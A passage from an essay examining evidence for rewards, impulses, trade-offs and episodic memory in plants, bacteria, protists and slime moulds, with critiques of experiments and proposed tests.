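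This is what risk-sensitivity theory predicts for a hungry animal. Suppose an animal needs 5 units of food to survive the night. If one place always offers 4 and another offers either 2 or 6, only the second gives it a chance of surviving. If the steady place offers 6 and the other offers either 4 or 8, the animal should choose the steady place, because the other might leave it short. A pea that followed this rule would change its behaviour according to its need.

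But Dener and colleagues note that roots might produce the same pattern without any mechanism for dealing with risk, because root growth does not rise in proportion to nitrogen. In a made-up example, a root's local growth is 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8 at nutrient levels of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Extra nutrients then add more growth in the middle of the range than at either end.

| Average nutrient level | Growth in the steady pot | Growth in the changeable pot |
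|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2, the average of 0 and 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 6, the average of 4 and 8 |

The roots in each pot respond only to the soil around them, yet the plant as a whole appears to take risks when nutrients are scarce and avoid them when nutrients are plentiful. Dener and colleagues also mention effects at the level of the whole plant, so the mechanism may be more complicated. An experimenter could test whether the plant's need matters by adding a third pot with a rich supply of nutrients. If this made the plant favour the steady pot over the variable one, even though the soil in those two had not changed, the roots would be responding to the plant's overall condition.

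Peas also seem to respond to changes in their soil over time. In *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues (2010) found that peas put more growth into roots where nutrient levels were rising, even when their other roots had richer soil. The researchers suggest that plants may respond to anticipated supplies as well as present ones. A simpler possibility is that roots respond to the rate of change. Either way, the experiment varied the nutrient supply, not the plant's need for nutrients.

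Experiments on other root responses in peas give reason for caution. In *Pisum sativum has no competitive responses to neighbors*, Mobley, Kruse and McNickle (2022) tried five times to reproduce earlier results on how peas respond to neighbours and pot size. They assumed the published results were right and kept adjusting their methods to resemble the originals, but could not reproduce any of the results. They then combined their experiments with published ones, for a total of 18 experiments from 10 studies of six varieties. Each experiment compared a pea alone in a pot with peas that shared a pot twice as large, so that each plant had the same space and nutrients.

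Some of the published studies had found that peas grew more roots beside a neighbour, some that they grew fewer, and some no difference. Combined, the studies gave an average effect of −0.03 standard deviations. The 95 per cent interval, from −0.61 to 0.58, is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. The estimated variation between experiments was about ten times as large as the average effect. The conflicting results had encouraged the idea that peas adjust their roots in sophisticated ways to suit each situation, but Mobley and colleagues attribute them to chance in small samples. They found no sign that researchers had left unwelcome results unpublished.

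The meta-analysis did not test whether peas prefer steady or changeable soil, so it doesn't refute Dener and colleagues. But it means their result and the work on rising nutrients both need repeating in larger experiments before they can support strong conclusions. Mobley and colleagues themselves recommend repeating studies of finer root behaviour in peas.

### What a trade-off shows

A *Mimosa* that accepts more danger when it is hungry makes what biologists call a motivational trade-off: it gives up some of one good, or accepts some harm, depending on how strong another need is. Sentience researchers are interested in crabs and bees that do this because these trade-offs seem to require the animal to weigh unlike things, such as food and injury, against each other. Researchers usually suggest that the animal puts both on a common scale of value and then chooses.

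A plant can balance competing needs without a central organ that chooses between them, as the pores of its leaves show. It has to open these pores to take in carbon dioxide, but it loses water while they are open. Two guard cells surround each pore, and it opens as they swell. Light makes them swell, and abscisic acid, a hormone that builds up during drought, makes them shrink. With moderate light and some of the hormone, the pore ends up partly open. As the plant gets drier, the pore closes further, so the plant loses less water but also takes in less carbon dioxide. Strips of leaf skin that have been peeled off and placed in a dish also respond to light and the hormone, so the response doesn't depend on a centre elsewhere in the plant.

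The pressure inside guard cells is a common scale, but only for the influences that reach those cells. It does not compare water with nitrogen for a root, or light with safety for a *Mimosa* leaflet. A general scale of value would make different trade-offs consistent with one another. Suppose a plant gives up at most two units of light to gain one of water, and at most three of water to gain one of nitrogen. If it used a single scale with fixed rates of exchange, it would give up at most six units of light for one of nitrogen. Separate local mechanisms could produce any other figure. An organism with a general scale might still fail this test if its rates of exchange changed with its needs, so an experimenter would have to measure all three trade-offs while the organism's condition stayed the same.

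Salt and gravity can interact in an even simpler way. A root senses gravity partly through heavy starch grains that sink in cells near its tip, and salt can break these grains down. A root in salty soil may therefore turn away from the vertical partly because its sense of gravity has weakened. This doesn't require the root to compare salt with gravity, even if it looks to an observer as though the root is putting the danger of salt first.

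A genuine trade-off shows that the response isn't a fixed reflex to one stimulus, because the effect of that stimulus depends on another influence. When the other influence is a shortage inside the organism, as in *Mimosa*, the trade-off is also evidence for a need-dependent tendency. But the balancing may take place in a pair of cells, and we can't tell from the trade-off alone whether the organism feels hunger or fear.

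### A body that can grow both ways

Animals have to choose between actions because they have one body to move. A donkey midway between hay and water can't walk to both at once, and if it stands still it gets neither. Its nervous system therefore has to act on one tendency for a while and suppress the other. Roboticists and neuroscientists call this action selection.

Evolution has probably put more pressure on animals than on plants to have impulses that take control of the whole body, because an animal can't move in two directions at once. *Plants as Intelligent and Information Processing Organisms* notes that plants have a more modular form than animals. They build themselves from repeated parts, such as shoots and side roots, and many of these parts can grow at the same time. A plant midway between water and nitrogen can therefore send roots to both. The roots still compete for sugar,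 but the plant can divide it in any proportion, such as 60 per cent to the wetter side and 40 per cent to the side with more nitrogen.

A plant may be growing in dozens of places at once, but it seldom has to stop one activity to begin another. This is a better reason to doubt that plants have impulses than the one Bach gives in *How to build an artificially intelligent plant*.

Plants sometimes favour one response over others. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe an experiment in which Gruntman and colleagues simulated different neighbours around *Potentilla reptans*, a creeping plant that can grow taller, make broader leaves or spread sideways. The plants grew most upright among dense neighbours of similar height, which they could outgrow. Among tall, dense neighbours they made the largest leaves, and among tall but sparse ones they sent out longer runners. These responses compete for the same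 resources. However, the experiment varied the neighbours, not how badly the plant needed light.

A growing shoot tip can also inhibit side buds, partly by sending down auxin. Many of these buds start to grow after a gardener cuts off the tip. Competition and inhibition therefore occur in plants, but between parts of the body. Flowering comes closer to committing the whole organism. An annual such as *Arabidopsis* switches its growing tip to making flowers, moves resources from its leaves into seeds, and then dies. Some varieties delay flowering until after a winter. But unlike eating, flowering does not make up a shortage, and an annual goes through it only once.

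Seedlings with a single shoot are a more promising place to look for impulses. A young dodder plant has one stem and only a few days' reserves, so if two hosts are in opposite directions, it can reach only one. An experimenter could place a weak host nearby on one side and a better one farther away on the other, and give some seedlings extra sugar. If the seedlings given sugar grew towards the better host and the others towards the nearer one, their need would be affecting a choice that commits almost the entire plant.

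## Could a plant remember an episode?

Bach hedges about pleasure, pain and impulses in plants, but in *How to build an artificially intelligent plant* he writes that they "won't have episodic memory". Plants do keep traces of past events, some for half a minute and others for life. Whether a trace could be a memory of an event depends on how much of the event it preserves.

### Three kinds of memory

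Following the psychologist Endel Tulving, researchers usually contrast episodic memory with two other kinds. Procedural memory is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and semantic memory is knowing facts, such as that Bamako is the capital of Mali. Brown (2023), in *Episodic Memory and Unrestricted Learning*, defines an episodic memory as a rich memory of a particular past event. A memory is rich if it binds many details together, so that recalling one makes the others easier to recall. It is particular if it concerns one event rather than a type of event. Someone who remembers what school lunches were generally like has a rich memory of a type of event. Someone who knows that she passed an algebra exam at sixteen, but can't recall sitting it, remembers a particular event but not richly.

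The plant biologist Daniel Chamovitz, interviewed by Cook (2012) in *Do Plants Think?*, argues that plants "definitely remember" if remembering means encoding, storing and retrieving information. But he credits them only with elements of "anoetic" consciousness, which involves sensing and reacting without any knowledge of the past. Tulving paired this with procedural memory, so plants would have procedural memory at most in Tulving's scheme. Even that fits poorly, because procedural memory covers learned skills such as cycling, and a flytrap can close without practice. According to The Brains Blog, Chamovitz thinks plant behavior doesn't match any of the three kinds of memory well. A *Mimosa* that has stopped folding comes closest, because repetition has changed how it responds.

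The conditions of encoding, storage and retrieval are also easy to meet. The blog post, by a philosopher, counts one thing as carrying information about another if the two vary together, as a bird's tracks do with the bird, and counts the information as retrieved when it influences later behaviour. By that standard, a dented car door stores information about a collision and retrieves it whenever the dent makes the door stick.

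### What a flytrap keeps of a touch

Hiraku Suda and his colleagues engineered Venus flytraps to carry a calcium sensor, then touched a single trigger hair with a needle and watched the calcium in the leaf. According to Japan's National Institute for Basic Biology (NIBB, 2020), the first touch raised the calcium level, a second raised it further, and the trap closed only when the level passed a threshold. The level falls between touches, so the second touch must come soon. Asian Scientist's *How The Venus Flytrap Remembers Without A Brain* gives the limit as 30 seconds, while Chamovitz gives about 20. Usually a struggling insect touches the hairs again in that time but a raindrop doesn't.

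An example with invented numbers shows what this kind of trace loses. Suppose each touch adds 1 unit of calcium, the level halves every 30 seconds, and the trap closes at 1.5. Thirty seconds after a touch, 0.5 units are left, so a second touch raises the level to 1.5 and the trap closes. If the second touch comes after a minute instead, only 0.25 units are left, so the level reaches 1.25 and the trap stays open. But a level of 0.5 could come from one touch 30 seconds ago or from two touches, about 100 and 40 seconds ago. The next touch closes the trap in either case, and you can't tell from the calcium level which history occurred.

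Prey that keeps struggling sets off more action potentials. In the University of Würzburg's *How the Venus flytrap counts*, the plant physiologist Rainer Hedrich refers to further calcium thresholds for later responses and to the hormone jasmonate, which helps to start digestion. He wants to know whether the same cells react to the first two action potentials and to the third and fourth. But even an exact count of four touches would not include when each one happened or which hair the insect touched.

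### A winter recorded cell by cell

In the varieties of *Arabidopsis* that flower after winter, a gene called *FLC* holds back flowering until weeks of cold gradually silence it, a process called vernalisation. A cell's DNA is wound around proteins called histones. Cold leads to a chemical mark on the histones at *FLC*, and when the weather warms up, the mark spreads along the gene and keeps it switched off.

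*Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* (Farkas and Dobránszki, 2024) describes how Berry and colleagues located this record in the cell. They labelled the two copies of *FLC* differently in the cells of *Arabidopsis* plants. In some cells one copy was on and the other was off, so each copy must carry its own record. If the record were a substance spread through the whole cell, both copies would be in the same state. When a cell divides, its daughter cells inherit the same pattern.

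The longer the cold lasts, the more copies of the gene switch off, so the plant as a whole has something like a running total of cold. The copies stay off for the rest of the plant's life, but the plant resets the gene when it makes seeds, so each generation needs its own winter. The total doesn't record when the cold happened. It also doesn't separate duration from temperature, because some temperatures silence the gene faster than others. A long spell at a less effective temperature could silence as many copies as a shorter spell at a more effective one.

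### Drought, heat and inherited marks

Mild stress can prepare a plant to respond faster or more strongly to later stress, an effect botanists call priming. In a study reviewed by Farkas and Dobránszki, Ding and colleagues repeatedly dried and rewatered *Arabidopsis* plants while tracking four genes that respond to drying. Two of the genes responded the same way every time, but the other two became more active in plants that had dried out before. This difference lasted through five days of normal watering but had disappeared after seven.

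A stronger response therefore shows that the plant dried out at some time in the past few days, but not on which day. It may not even show that the stress was drought, because drought, cold and salt activate many of the same genes, and exposure to one can prepare a plant for another.

After heat, a plant can maintain the record through a feedback loop. Two *Arabidopsis* proteins, REF6 and HSFA2, each increase production of the other, so their levels can stay high after the heat has passed, even as cells grow and divide. Offspring can inherit this state. In other experiments, *Arabidopsis* plants treated with ultraviolet light or part of a bacterial protein had cells that exchanged similar stretches of DNA more often, and so did their untreated descendants for at least four generations. Farkas and Dobránszki caution that few studies have tested how stable such inheritance is, and that seeds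 may pick up effects directly while they develop on the mother plant. Even a stable inherited mark could not be a memory of an episode, because the offspring did not live through it.

Fred Adams, who compares a plant to a garage door, claims that plants respond only to the here and now. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo dispute this, and they are right that a plant's response can depend on something that is already over. But the response depends on a level, a total or a state of readiness that many different pasts could have produced.

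A tree's wood is probably the closest thing a plant has to a dated record. A forester can identify a drought from a narrow ring, count the rings to find the year, and see from a scar which side of the trunk a fire burned. The wood therefore preserves what happened, where and when. But nobody has found anything in the tree that retrieves those dates or uses them to guide its growth.

### Jays, cuttlefish and the age of a worm

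In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson devised a test of memory for events that doesn't require an animal to describe them. They let scrub jays, which hide food and return for it later, hide wax worms, which they prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. After a short wait, jays that had learned that worms rot searched first where they had hidden worms, but after a long wait they searched where they had hidden peanuts. To do this, they had to combine what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Jays that had never found their worms rotten still preferred worms after the long wait, so the other jays hadn't switched to peanuts because they forgot the worms sooner.

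In *Episodic Memory in Animals* (2024), Boyle and Brown review later experiments in which jays also took account of how fast different foods spoil and who had watched them hide the food. Researchers have found similar abilities in mammals, other birds, bees and cuttlefish. In 2013 Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues taught cuttlefish that one food would be available again soon after they ate it, while a food they preferred would be available in another place only after a longer delay. The cuttlefish then chose where to go according to how long ago they had eaten.

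The cuttlefish are especially relevant to whether plants could have episodic memory because their brains evolved separately from those of vertebrates. All vertebrates have a counterpart of the human hippocampus, a brain structure important for episodic memory, but cuttlefish do not. If cuttlefish have episodic memory, organisms can have it without that structure.

Many researchers call these abilities "episodic-like" because a jay might pass the test without recalling hiding the worm. It might know only that there is an old worm beside the stone, much as a person can know that the milk in the fridge is a week old without remembering the trip to the shop. Brea and colleagues built models in which ordinary associative learning, together with a mechanism that tracks the age of each memory, could account for how jays hide and recover food. They compared one of these models with another that replays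 past events. Bees may need an even simpler mechanism, since their sense of "when" may be limited to the time of day.

Some experiments test animals on a detail that seemed unimportant when they encountered it. Pigeons, dogs, rats and dolphins have passed these tests. Passing is better evidence of a rich memory, because a record made only for the task would probably leave the detail out. Brain recordings from chickadees bear on whether a memory is of a particular event. When a chickadee hides food, its hippocampus produces a distinctive pattern of activity, which reappears shortly before the bird retrieves the food but not when it merely visits the place.

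Tulving also thought that episodic memory involves a feeling of reliving the event, and some sceptics conclude that nobody could demonstrate it in an animal. Boyle and Brown reply that those who require this feeling disagree about what it is, and that researchers can look for parts of it, such as a representation of how the event was laid out in space and time. Other sceptics argue that animals can't represent events as a narrative, or that they lack a feeling of remembering, and so have a different kind of memory. Boyle and Brown think episodic memory might vary between species and still be episodic memory, just as a fish's two-chambered heart and a mammal's four-chambered heart are both hearts. They concede that nobody has a settled way to decide when a difference makes it a different kind of memory. It would be remarkable to find even structured knowledge of what, where and when in a plant.

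### A version for peas

A botanist could adapt the jay experiment to a pea with its roots divided between two pots. On the same day, one pot gets a dose of nitrate and the other a dose of phosphate. In training, the nitrate pot always gets a second dose after 3 days and the phosphate pot after 10, and the experimenter swaps the sides at random between rounds. In the test, neither pot gets a second dose. A plant that combined what, where and when should grow more new root on the nitrate side just before day 3, and more on the phosphate side just before day 10.

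Traces that fade at different rates could produce the same result. Nitrate might stimulate a root strongly for a few days, and phosphate might do so weakly for two weeks. The experiment therefore needs a second group of peas, trained with the intervals reversed:

| Explanation | Nitrate returns after 3 days, phosphate after 10 | Phosphate returns after 3 days, nitrate after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The plant combines what, where and when | nitrate side first, then phosphate side | phosphate side first, then nitrate side |
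| The two traces fade at different rates | nitrate side first, then phosphate side | nitrate side first, then phosphate side |

Even a positive result would be less impressive in a pea than in a jay. The jay flies away after hiding its food, so it has to store the location, whereas the pea's root stays where the dose was, and any lasting change in that root is already in the right place. To test whether the rest of the plant has a record of the place, the experimenter could cut off all the roots after the doses and let new ones grow into fresh soil on both sides. If the new growth still depended on which side had received nitrate and how long ago, at least part of the record must have been outside the old roots, though it might be only a chemical difference between the two sides of the stem.

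The main practical obstacle is training. A pea lives only a few months, so there would be time for only a handful of ten-day rounds, and no experiment has convincingly shown that peas can learn even that a fan predicts light. A failed test would reveal little about whether the plants remember events, because they might never have learned when the doses return.

### What would a plant do with an episode?

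Bach would have his artificial plant use pattern matching when its automatic regulation fails, and he assigns that job to episodic memory. An ordinary plant may rarely need this if its automatic responses already cover most of what it can do. Even then, matching actions to a pattern often requires only a summary of past events, as Brown shows with the example of an animal that collects nectar.

To predict how much nectar a place will have, the animal could store the amount from every visit, add them up and divide. Or it could keep only an average and the number of visits, t, and update the average each time:

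new average = ((t − 1) × old average + latest amount) / t

If three visits yield 2, 4 and 9 units, the running average goes from 2 to 3 to 5, which equals the total of 15 divided by 3. The animal can forget the individual visits and still make the same prediction. Remembering them would also have disadvantages. Brown argues that storing single events separately requires special structure in a network of neurons, because the simplest kind of learning merges them. Remembering an unusual event can mislead, as when people who have seen a house burn down overestimate the risk of fire.

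Individual memories become useful when the animal needs to know something it didn't anticipate. Suppose the first two visits were in the shade and the third was in the sun. An animal that remembers each visit in detail can compare them at once, while one that kept only the average amount of nectar needs new visits to find out whether light matters. The animal must remember the amount and the light together, because separate averages wouldn't show that the sunny visit yielded the most nectar. Since it can't know in advance which details will matter, it has to remember many of them.

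Brown calls this "unrestricted learning" because the learner can keep adding factors to its model of the world as it gains experience. He proposes that evolution favoured episodic memory because it makes such learning possible. He supports this proposal mainly with examples from everyday thinking, and says that testing whether the brain works this way would need detailed models and data from behaviour and the brain.

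If Brown is right, plants may have little use for remembering episodes. Vernalisation registers only whether the plant has had enough cold, and the plant's genes determine in advance what counts as evidence of that. If late frosts became more likely after warm winters, natural selection could produce a response to that pattern in later generations, but an individual plant has no known way to discover it.

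Another possible reason is that a plant can't go back to where something happened. A jay returns to its hidden food, and people use episodic memory to find their keys. But a plant never leaves the place where things have happened to it, so its past there may be especially relevant to its future. An oak may spend centuries on ground that floods, beside a path where deer feed every spring. A plant could therefore benefit a great deal from remembering seasonal and repeated threats.

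Plants can handle many of these threats without remembering particular events. The leaves of many plants turn overnight towards where the sun will rise, which takes an internal clock but no memory of a particular dawn. Priming helps when dry spells come close together, and a plant that forgets after a week doesn't keep using resources to stay ready for a drought that doesn't come.

A record of particular events would help more with threats that depend on unusual combinations of conditions. If caterpillars were worst in dry springs that followed mild winters, an oak might eventually learn the pattern from its own past. But by the age of sixty it might have been through only three such outbreaks, which is very little to learn from, so a moderate defence every spring might well serve it better.

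Immobility is therefore a better explanation of why a plant would have little use for a map than of why it would have no memory of events. A stronger reason to doubt that plants remember events is that their known responses depend on a few quantities that a total or a fading trace can track. This doesn't prove that plants lack episodic memory, because, as Boyle and Brown note, it could be a by-product of some other trait, with no use of its own. But researchers know of no system in plants that might have produced it that way.

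### Pain without a past

An organism could lack episodic memory and still feel pain. In *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt and his co-authors reject plant consciousness, but they write that the most basic kind of consciousness, which they also call sentience, doesn't involve episodic memory. Chamovitz denies that plants suffer pain, but his reason is that they have no brain.

People with amnesia can learn from pain without keeping an episodic memory of it. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient who could not retain new memories of events. He once hid a pin in his hand and pricked her when they shook hands. She soon forgot the incident but was later reluctant to shake his hand, and couldn't explain why.

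The trace that links an action to a later reward or punishment need not be an episodic memory either. Plant cells can hold a trace for about half a minute, as calcium in a flytrap shows. A slowly growing root would need a trace that lasts much longer, but it would not need to remember the day it started growing.

Episodic memory affects which pleasures and pains are possible. Boyle and Brown mention regret, fond reminiscence and traumatic flashbacks, as well as the ability to see a present joy or sorrow in a wider context. A dental patient, for example, can take comfort in remembering that the drilling was soon over last time. An organism without episodic memory would have neither the flashbacks nor this comfort.

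According to Parovel (2026), in *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, Fechner thought that plants live entirely in the present, without memory or anticipation, but might have stronger sensations than ours. He reasoned that a plant is immersed in earth, water, air and light, can't escape changes in them, and must respond as they come. In people the senses serve a higher mental life, he argued, whereas in a plant sensory life "manages its business independently". To those who thought that feeling requires nerves, he replied that a violin needs strings to make music but a flute does not.

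Fechner knew that *Mimosa* reacts more slowly the more often something touches it, so he can't have meant that the past has no effect on a plant. He more likely meant that plants don't represent the past or the future. He was right that an organism could feel something now without recalling anything earlier. His suggestion that plants feel more intensely than people is much weaker, because lacking one ability doesn't necessarily strengthen another. It also assumes that plants feel something. A thermostat lacks memory and anticipation too, and nobody infers from this that it feels cold more intensely than people do.

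## Do bacteria, protists and slime moulds have rewards or impulses?

Like plants, single-celled organisms have no neurons, but many swim or crawl, so experimenters can test them for rewards and impulses much faster than they can test plants. Biologists have worked most on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the slime mould *Physarum*, and two protists (single-celled eukaryotes), *Stentor* and *Paramecium*.

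### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims in a straight run for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a random new direction. Rotary motors turn its flagella. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards, and when some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. The bacterium can't steer, but it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so on average it drifts towards food.

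It is too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends usefully, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago:

- Receptors on its surface bind an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
- This makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active. The enzyme's product is what switches the motors to clockwise, so the cell tumbles less.
- Other enzymes then slowly add methyl groups, small chemical tags, to the receptors. The tags cancel the effect of the attractant, and tumbling returns to its usual rate even if the concentration stays high.
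- If the concentration falls, the receptors have more tags than they need, and the cell tumbles more often until enzymes remove some.

The number of tags lags behind the concentration, so it serves as a record of the recent past. In an example with invented numbers, the record starts at 10 and moves halfway towards the present concentration every second:

| Second | Concentration | Record | Difference | Tumbles |
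|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | +2 | rarer |
| 2 | 14 | 11 | +3 | rarer still |
| 3 | 14 | 12.5 | +1.5 | a little rarer |
| 4 | 14 | 13.25 | +0.75 | nearly the usual rate |
| 5 | 12 | 13.6 | −1.6 | more frequent |

A concentration of 12 makes tumbles rarer in the first second and more frequent in the fifth. The difference indicates whether things are getting better or worse, much like the pleasure signal in Bach's MicroPsi, which also follows the change in a quantity. But it affects only the present run. It works as an error signal whose reference point is the recent past instead of a fixed target. The methyl groups adjust the receptors to the amount of attractant, regardless of whether the last run went well. This mechanism has no reinforcement signal, because a run that led to food doesn't make the cell more likely to swim that way again.

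When the bacterium prolongs a good run, it isn't being rewarded in the way a rat is when it learns to press a lever. The difference can be described with the formal theory of reinforcement learning, which *From reinforcement learning to agency* (Seifert, Sealander and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying to simple organisms. The paper defines an agent's policy, π(a|s), as the probability that it takes action a when the world is in state s. The bacterium's actions are swimming on and tumbling, and the relevant state is whether the concentration is rising or falling. It might tumble with a probability of 0.3 per second when the concentration is rising and 0.8 when it is falling. Natural selection could have set these probabilities, and a good or bad outcome doesn't change them, whereas the rat's policy changes with the outcomes of its actions.

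The bacterium is also a poor candidate for impulses, although it always moves as a whole. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent together and found that it responded to whichever was present at the more effective concentration. This is a kind of competition, but the receptors all act on the same enzyme, so the balancing is as local as in the guard cells of a leaf. Adler had also shown that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. In those cases the signal depends on the chemical outside the cell, regardless of whether the cell needs food.

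### The many ways a Stentor avoids harm

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell, up to about a millimetre long, that anchors itself at one end and sweeps food into the other with its cilia. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor roeseli* responds when an irritant keeps hitting it. It bends away, then reverses the beat of its cilia, contracts, and finally lets go and swims off. Jennings took care to rule out fatigue, and argued that experience had made the cell respond more effectively.

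Most biologists stopped believing his results after two psychologists failed to reproduce them. But as Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, the psychologists had used another species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims more. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena tested the right species by directing a stream of tiny plastic beads at it. Individual cells varied and often skipped a step, but the milder responses generally came before contraction, and contraction before detachment. The cell biologist Wallace Marshall told Williams, in an interview for *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, that the cell chooses among several possible responses in a defined order.

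An ordered series of responses need not involve competing impulses. An alarm clock that rings louder every minute also responds in a fixed order, though it does only one thing. The cell could have a single level of irritation that rises with each burst of beads and triggers each response at a different threshold.

The choice between contracting again and detaching doesn't quite fit that picture, however. Dexter and colleagues found it consistent with the toss of a fair coin, in which case half of the cells would detach at the first opportunity, half of the rest at the next, and so on. If irritation were building up towards a threshold, detachment should become more likely with each contraction, but the odds of a coin toss stay the same. This last step therefore doesn't seem to depend on how many times the cell has contracted or on steadily growing irritation.

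Contraction and detachment each involve the whole *Stentor* cell, whereas plants mostly lack whole-organism responses. Both also interrupt feeding, so the cell can't feed and escape at the same time. These experiments don't show whether the cell's needs affect which it does. An experimenter could test this by starving some cells, feeding others, and directing the same beads at both. If the hungry cells stayed attached longer than the fed ones where food was plentiful, but let go just as readily where there was none, that would be good evidence of competing impulses.

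### Can a Stentor learn what a tap means?

*Stentor coeruleus* contracts into a ball when something taps its dish. If the taps continue, it contracts less and less often, and so loses less feeding time. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, an eLife paper published with public reviews but not yet revised, reports an unusually large test of this habituation, covering 1,200 cells. Each cell received 60 taps, a break of between one and five hours, and 60 more taps. After the break, the cells again responded at close to their original rate but habituated faster than before, so some trace of the first series must have lasted. The researchers propose a short-term memory and a slower one that affects how quickly the cell relearns.

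How the cell stores these traces is less clear. UCSF (2026) announced that *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. The study behind the announcement, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), also found that drugs that block protein production sped up habituation in *Stentor*. In animals, such drugs usually impair the formation of lasting memories. *Stentor* and neurons may therefore share many molecular parts but use them differently.

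Samuel Gershman and his colleagues at Harvard have reported associative learning in the same species, in a preprint not yet peer reviewed. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, they gave the cells a weak tap, which alone caused only a modest response, followed one second later by a strong tap. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a cell needs to extend again. After the first ten pairs, the cells contracted at the weak tap, but this response faded with further repetition. Plausibly, the cells first learned that the weak tap predicts the strong one and then habituated to both.

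A comparison with cells that got the same taps at unrelated times would show whether strong taps alone make a cell more responsive to any tap. Either way, the strong tap came regardless of what the cell did, so it was not a punishment.

Amoebae may be able to learn associations too. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) combined an electric field with a peptide that attracts amoebae. The research followed more than 700 amoebae, according to *Cell Motility and Cancer*. In a strong field alone, amoebae crawl towards the negative electrode. The experimenters put the peptide on the positive side, and afterwards many amoebae crawled that way in the field even without the peptide. Unlike Pavlov's metronome, the field already had a strong effect before training. Exposure to the peptide might have changed how the cells respond to electricity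 without teaching them to associate the two.

### Beatrice Gelber and the baited wire

The best-known claim that a single cell learns from reward dates from 1952. The psychologist Beatrice Gelber tested whether *Paramecium*, which eats bacteria, would learn to approach a wire that had carried them. She lowered a platinum wire into the cells' fluid for 15 seconds at a time, baiting it with bacteria on every third trial. When she then lowered a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before training. Untrained cells and cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such increase.

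Gelber then looked for features of animal learning. *Paramecium* still clung to the wire three hours after training if she had spaced out the trials, but not if she had crowded them together. In later work the effect lasted up to 12 hours. The trained cells did not approach the wire when she tested them in the dark, so she thought they detected it by light.

The psychologist Donald Jensen replied that the bait had changed the fluid rather than the cells, because some bacteria would have come off the wire and *Paramecium* gathers where there are bacteria. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the fluid between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got her result, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the fluid vigorously before the last test. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium,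 a “Swimming Neuron”* gives more weight to another of their findings: the cells also clung to the wire when the whole experiment, including training, took place in the dark, so they can't have learned to recognise the wire by light.

Gershman and colleagues nevertheless think that Gelber convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning. They suggest that stirring spread the bacteria through the dish, so the wire no longer predicted where food was. Animals stop responding to a signal when food is just as common without it. This explanation is possible, but in the animal experiments the signal and the food were unrelated over many trials, while Katz and Deterline stirred only once. It would be surprising if a cell unlearned everything so quickly. A more plausible explanation, suggested by the planarian researcher James McConnell, is that the stirring disturbed the cells. He noted that even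 a well-trained rat might not run its maze immediately after being shaken.

A cleaner experiment would put trained cells into fresh fluid and untrained cells into the fluid left over from training, move other cells between dishes to control for the disturbance, and then lower a clean wire into each dish. The trained cells should gather at the wire if Gelber was right, and the untrained cells should if Jensen was right.

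In 1979, Todd Hennessey and two colleagues tested *Paramecium* without bait. They paired a vibration with an electric shock, and the cells learned to respond to the vibration. Cells did not learn when the vibration and shock were unrelated in time, which is the right control. Other cells retained the response for up to 24 hours. This is better evidence of Pavlovian learning than the wire experiment, although other experiments with shock or heat have given inconsistent results.

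Gelber called the bacteria she used as food a reinforcement, and her experiment comes close to operant learning because only the cells that reached the wire got the food on it. But the wire and food arrived on a schedule regardless of what the cells did, so the results don't show that a cell repeated an action because it had brought food. Other studies set out to test that directly. Over repeated trials, *Paramecium* in a narrow tube became faster at escaping by swimming downwards, as if escape rewarded the movement. Hinkle and Wood then tried *Stentor* with the exit at the top, and it still swam downwards more and more.

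### A slime mould crosses a bitter bridge

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that can spread over several square metres, according to *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026). In 2016 Romain Boisseau and colleagues in Toulouse made it cross a bridge to reach food. The experiment lasted nine days and compared three groups, according to theGIST's *Single-Cell Learning* (2016). Two groups met a harmless dose of a bitter substance on the bridge, quinine for one and caffeine for the other, while the third had a plain bridge. At first *Physarum* crossed the bitter bridges slowly and by a thin strand, but with practice it crossed them about as fast as the plain one. Exhaustion is an unlikely explanation for this change, because cells that had got used to quinine still slowed down at caffeine, and the original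 response came back after a break without the bitter substance.

Food lay beyond every bridge, so it may have rewarded the crossing, or it may only have prompted the slime mould to cross. An experimenter could test this by putting food beyond the bitter bridge for some cells and giving the others the same amount at a different time. If only the first group sped up, the outcome of crossing would matter.

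*Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that two habituated slime moulds can also share what they have learned with an untrained one by fusing with it. In 2019 Aurèle Boussard and colleagues habituated *Physarum* to salt and found that it had absorbed sodium, which it kept through a month of dormancy along with its tolerance. Slime moulds that the researchers forced to absorb sodium became tolerant without the usual training. If salt inside the cell makes salt outside less repellent, fusion may pass on the tolerance simply by passing on some of the salt. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports the view that this still counts as learning, because the classical definition of habituation concerns behaviour and doesn't specify a mechanism. That is true only if the definition allows a memory to consist of the substance the organism is ignoring.

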